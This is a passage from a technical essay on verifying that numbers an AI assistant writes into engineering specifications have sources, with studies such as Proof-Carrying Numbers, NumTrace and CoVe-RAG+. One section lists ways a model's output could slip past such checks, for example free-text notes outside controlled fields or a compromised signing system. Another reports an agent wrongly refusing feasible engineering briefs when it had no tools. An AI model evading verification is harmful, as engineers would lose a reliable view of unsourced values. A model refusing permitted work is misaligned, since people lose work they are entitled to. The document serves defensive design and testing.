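Four of the five values now have sources, but the software still won't release the construction issue because the fifth, for the anchor, has none. The designer can't clear the anchor by typing "approved", because the software accepts only the building department's written decision for this item. It could still release a copy marked "for pricing only", since nobody will install anything from that copy.

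### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A model can retrieve the right value and then print a different one. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, a World Bank proposal, addresses this last stage. Each value that the system retrieves becomes a structured claim:

c = ⟨identifier, indicator, entity, time, v\*, u, m⟩.

Here v\* is the reference value, u its unit and m further data, such as the version of the dataset. In one example, the indicator is economic growth, the entity is the Philippines, the time is 2024 and the value is 5.7%. The model has to wrap each number it writes in a tag containing the claim's identifier. The checker is part of the program that displays the answer, so the model has no control over it. The checker looks up the claim and compares the model's number with v\* under one of four rules.

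| Rule | When the number passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | It equals the claim's value | 14 for 14 |
| Rounded | Both are equal after rounding to a set precision | 5.7 for 5.692 |
| Alias | It equals the value after multiplying by a permitted scale | 1.1 thousand for 1,100 |
| Tolerance | It lies within a set margin and the text includes a word such as "about" | "About 275" for 276 |

A number that passes the check gets a mark that links to its source, one that fails gets a warning, and an untagged number gets no mark. Numbers are therefore treated as unverified by default. In Solatorio's demonstration, the display showed a warning because the checker used the exact rule and the model had rounded 5.69201612823412 to 5.69.

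Engineers would need to choose the rules carefully. If a drawing gives a 5.3 mm hole for an M5 bolt, whole-number rounding would verify "5 mm", and the bolt probably wouldn't fit a hole that size. The alias rule as written also doesn't require the word "thousand", so a plain "1.1" could match 1,100.

Solatorio proves several properties of the checker:

- Every verified number matches a claim under the chosen rule.
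- A number with no tag, an unknown identifier or a failed comparison never counts as verified.
- A correctly tagged number that satisfies the rule always passes.
- Making the rules stricter never adds a number to the verified set.
- The model can't create a mark by typing a tick or the word "verified".

The proofs are short because these properties follow almost directly from how the checker works. They assume that the code does what the design specifies, and they don't show that the claims are true or that the model will use tags. Solatorio reports that early experiments produced tags with "reasonable recall" but gives no figures. The current design doesn't cover derived values, so the bracket's 50 mm hole spacing would stay unverified even though the plate length and edge distances determine it.

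The four rules also compare only numbers, so the checker would pass "anchor hole: 14 mm" even if the model tagged it with the claim for the bracket's 14 mm bolt hole. A reader who opens the source information could notice the mismatch.

### An assistant limited to validated models

In *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant they built for engineers who make phototransistors, light sensors that amplify their own signal. Making a batch takes months, so engineers want to predict the amplification, or gain, from the manufacturing recipe.

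The assistant uses Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model that runs on a local machine, and gives it two tools. One takes a recipe and returns a predicted gain with its standard error and a trust rating. The other takes a target gain and returns recipes that the statistical model predicts will reach it. The language model chooses the tool, passes it the inputs and puts the results into words, but does no arithmetic. If it has no tool for a question about quantities, it has to ask for the missing inputs. Each answer comes with a record of the tool, the inputs and the values returned.

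Amirabgir and colleagues conclude that the assistant cannot fabricate a numerical result, but they haven't tested how it behaves in conversation, and they describe no check on where the inputs came from. If an engineer forgets the oxide thickness and the language model passes a typical value to the tool, the tool will compute a real prediction for a recipe that nobody specified. The record would show the thickness, so an attentive engineer could notice the added value.

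A number with a source can also be a poor prediction. When the researchers tested a simpler version of the prediction model on production runs it hadn't seen, R² was only 0.11 to 0.16, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average. The typical error was 111 to 115 units, for devices with gains of around 1,000. About half of the variation lies between production runs, and the recipe can't account for most of it. A "high" trust rating means only that the data contain similar recipes. An engineer should therefore see "predicted" beside the number as well as the name of the tool.

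### Letting a model check its own draft

Many systems rely on the model to find its own errors. In Chain-of-Verification, the model writes a draft, turns the facts in it into questions, answers them from memory and revises the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) combines this method with retrieval in a system called CoVe-RAG+. The model answers the questions from engineering documents, and the system fetches more documents if its confidence in an answer is low and flags claims it can't verify.

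| Method | Precision | Recall | Factual support score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking alone | 0.36 | 0.38 | 55.9 |
| Retrieval alone | 0.40 | 0.46 | 60.8 |
| CoVe-RAG+ | 0.48 | 0.50 | 71.4 |

Retrieval helped more than self-checking, and combining them worked best. Five mechanical engineers reviewed 100 answers and rated the combination's factual accuracy at 4.6 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for self-checking. Joseph gives the improvement as 28% and in one place attributes it to precision, but the figure matches the rise in the factual support score over self-checking. The combination's precision was a third higher than that of self-checking and a fifth higher than that of retrieval alone.

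A precision of 0.48 is still far too low for a specification. The models, Mistral 7B and LLaMA 2, are old, and current ones would do much better, but two causes of error would remain. Unclear requests caused 12% of the hallucinations, and a model that has misunderstood a request will probably misunderstand it again when it writes the questions. Outdated standards caused 8% of the errors, and checking a draft against an outdated standard confirms the outdated value.

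Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The comparison with the claim either succeeds or fails, however sure the model is.

### Ways around the source requirement

The claim that such a system "cannot fabricate" holds only for values that pass through every step, and even then it means only that a source contains the number. A wrong or unsupported value can still reach the specification in at least five ways.

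The most common error is probably a real value attached to the wrong thing. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents 540 questions about company filings. One question was how many shares of a games company the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256, which appears in a filing as the holding of one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645.

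Zhu and colleagues therefore score the value and its meaning separately. About 99% of the numbers from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed the value check. But 5.3% of Astra's numbers and 6.2% of Claude's passed it while referring to the wrong company, quantity, period, unit or scope, as did 14.9% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. On questions about group totals, fewer than half of each agent's numbers referred to the right thing, although these questions covered only nine groups. Drawings pose the same problem, because a note such as "typical unless noted" can determine which holes a diameter applies to without appearing near them.

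Repeating the calculation won't catch many of these errors. Guan and colleagues had a language model classify 190 wrong answers from a financial agent. The model attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to arithmetic or accounting errors.

A superseded edition is easier to catch if the record includes the edition, because software can compare it with the one the project has adopted. The calculation software should also be checked against the adopted edition. *Risks associated with using outdated design software* (2025), published by CROSS, a British scheme for reporting structural safety concerns, describes a concern that outdated software may be producing unsafe results. The Institution of Structural Engineers notes that firms may have to retire an AI tool built for the first-generation Eurocodes, the European structural design standards, when the second generation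 takes effect.

The model can also bypass the checks in free text. Even if the software controls the diameter field, the model can add a note such as "use standard 14 mm holes throughout". Code can search the text for digits outside the placeholders, which would also catch "T6", but it would miss "half-inch" and "approved" unless the firm adds number words and a list of restricted terms. The simplest rule is to block any sentence that contains a digit, number word or restricted term without a source record.

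The source of a value may also be a program that the model wrote. *From Natural Language to Materials Discovery* (2026) describes an agent that retrieves material properties from databases. If a database lacks a property, GPT-5-mini writes a program that derives it from related quantities, using relations from the literature. The software checks that the result is finite, has consistent units and falls within a reasonable range. This is a sensible way to screen thousands of candidate materials, but the relation may not hold for a particular material. A specification should label the result as an estimate and name the relation, even though a tool produced the number.

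The source may also be wrong. *Incorrect steel section properties in structural analysis software* (CROSS, 2026) describes an engineer who found incorrect data for a steel section in a design program's database. A source-bound system would have retrieved the bad entry, recorded its location and marked it as verified. The report stresses the importance of varied quality assurance.

Code can catch some errors of this kind because the properties of a steel beam have to agree with each other. British Steel's *UK sections datasheets* (2026) gives its smallest universal beam a second moment of area I of 473 cm⁴, which measures resistance to bending, and a radius of gyration r of 5.35 cm. The cross-sectional area is

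A = I / r² = 473 / 5.35² = 16.5 cm².

Steel weighs about 7,850 kg per cubic metre, so a metre of this beam should weigh 13.0 kg, which matches the table. If somebody had typed 743 instead of 473, the calculated mass would be 20.4 kg and the check would fail. A whole row copied from another beam would pass, so the software should also compare each row with a second source, such as the producer's table.

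Published guidance can be wrong too. CROSS's *Potential misapplication of shear enhancement in crane base design guidance* (2026) raises concerns about a worked example that engineers may have copied. Building Engineer's *Cross UK Report 1232 & 1170* suggests that suppliers of design software could notify all previous users of a confirmed error so that they can reassess earlier work. A firm that has stored its sources can find the affected projects, as it can when a code edition changes.

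### Corrupted and forged sources

People can also corrupt a source on purpose, for example by changing a yield strength on a mill certificate or putting a false approval letter in the project folder. The Institution of Structural Engineers warns that low-quality or inaccurate data can "poison" a dataset. It recommends version control so that a firm can return to an earlier copy, but this helps only after someone has noticed the problem.

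Comparing sources with each other catches some corrupted entries. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, tested a checker that blocks an answer when the retrieved evidence contradicts too much of it. It caught every planted contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of sound answers. A simpler method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of sound answers to catch them all. As Koomullil acknowledges, these checks can't catch errors that the model repeats consistently and that agree with a corrupted document collection. For example, they would miss a forged certificate if it were the only one in the folder.

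Digital signatures help detect forged mill certificates. The mill uses a secret key to calculate a code from the certificate, and anyone can check the code with the mill's public key. If somebody changes a digit in the certificate, the check fails. Solatorio proves that, with signed claims and under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker has a negligible chance of getting an altered claim marked as verified.

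A valid signature shows who issued a certificate and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the mill measured the strength correctly or that the certificate belongs to the plate in the workshop. To check that the certificate matches the plate, someone has to compare their batch numbers. The signing system also needs protection. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), which tests signed receipts for generated text, notes that the receipts can't protect against a compromise of the components that create or verify them. A firm should therefore keep its keys and checking code where the AI model has no permission to write.

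For approvals, the software can ignore the copy on file and check the issuing body's register just before release. This catches forged and lapsed approvals. If the register is offline, the software continues to treat the approval as missing.

### Whether better models will make the checks needless

If models become accurate enough, checking software could cause more trouble than it prevents. Leading models already copy about 99% of numbers correctly, and three of them rejected every impossible problem in Yang and Wang's main set. A future model might report gaps more reliably than most engineers do. Checking software also costs money to build and makes errors of its own. When Zhu and colleagues corrected faults in their scoring program, the share of Claude's numbers that passed the check on meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8% with no change to Claude's answers, so faults in the program had caused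 most of the earlier failures.

This is a good argument for removing checks on trivial values. It is weaker for important ones, partly because a model's performance varies, while a comparison between two stored numbers gives the same result every time. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) found that repeated runs gave different text 1 to 7% of the time, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. This variation is small, since more than 99% of the outputs were equivalent in meaning according to a language model. Changes over longer periods can be much larger. For example, Opus 5's rejections of Yang and Wang's flawed problems fell sharply within about a day.

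Rare errors also add up. If a model invents one value in 1,000, a specification with 200 values has an 18% chance of containing at least one invented value. As with asking a question, a check that catches every error is worth running when the error rate times the loss from an error exceeds the cost of the check.

Koomullil recommends formal checks where an error costs about ten times as much as a check. That ratio is the break-even point for a model with an error rate of 10%. At an error rate of 0.1%, an error has to cost 1,000 times as much as a check to justify one.

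The cost of a lookup has to include false alarms. Suppose a lookup costs $0.05, the wrong temper costs $4,000, and each false alarm takes $20 of the designer's time. With no false alarms, the lookup pays for itself if the model is wrong more than once in 80,000 cases. With Koomullil's false-alarm rate of 6.4%, the average cost per lookup rises to $1.33, and the model has to be wrong more than once in about 3,000 cases. Many checks will therefore stop being worth their cost as models improve, but an error that could injure someone costs far more than $4,000. The anchor will still need the building department's decision, however accurate the model becomes.

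Checks don't necessarily make an assistant more reluctant to answer. *Selecting and verifying load-bearing periodic cells for elastic-wave band gaps* (2026) gave OpenAI's Codex agent 78 engineering briefs, with and without tools for checking whether a design was possible. On the 54 briefs with a settled answer, the agent got 92% right with the tools and 43% without them, mainly because it wrongly refused fewer briefs when it had the tools. The same checker helped define the right answers, which favoured the agent when it had the tools. The result still suggests that a model with no means of checking may refuse work it could do.

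### Testing the whole system

A firm should test the document that the system releases, because a fault in any step can undo the others. The firm can start with issued specifications whose values all have known sources. For each specification, it makes a second version by deleting one value everywhere it appears in the drawings, schedules and notes, and an engineer confirms that nobody could derive the value from what remains. The system then processes both versions.

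The firm should report two rates. The missed-gap rate is the share of incomplete requests for which the system releases a value for the deleted item without marking it as an assumption. The false-alarm rate is the share of complete requests that the system blocks. A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference, as in this invented example with 200 pairs:

| System | Missed gaps | False alarms | Overall accuracy |
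|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 of 200 (30%) | 4 of 200 (2%) | 84% |
| B | 4 of 200 (2%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 84% |

System A might be good enough for early cost estimates. System B is much safer for construction documents, as long as its users don't routinely override it.

That habit depends on how common real gaps are. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 values are missing, and a system catches all of them but wrongly flags 6.4% of the other 950. It will produce 50 correct warnings and about 61 false ones, so more than half will be wrong. The paired test alone would not show this, because half of its requests are incomplete by design.

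Small tests can also give false confidence. If a system misses no gaps in n incomplete requests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true missed-gap rate is still about 3/n. That limit is about 10% after 30 requests without a miss and about 1% after 300.

Deleting values tests only one kind of failure. Other versions of the bracket request could give the diameter for a different part, replace revision C of the drawing with revision B, change one digit on a signed certificate, or ask for a free-text summary. Each type of test needs its own missed rate, because a system that catches every deleted value may still accept every outdated drawing.

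The firm should also report how many values the system declined to give. In the NumTrace tests, Claude and GPT-6 Astra declined 17 to 18% of the requested items and DeepSeek declined 3%, so comparing error rates alone would be unfair. Someone also has to check a sample of the test's verdicts by hand. When a financial analyst reviewed NumTrace's automatic scoring, about 20% of the failures on meaning and 5% of the passes were wrong.
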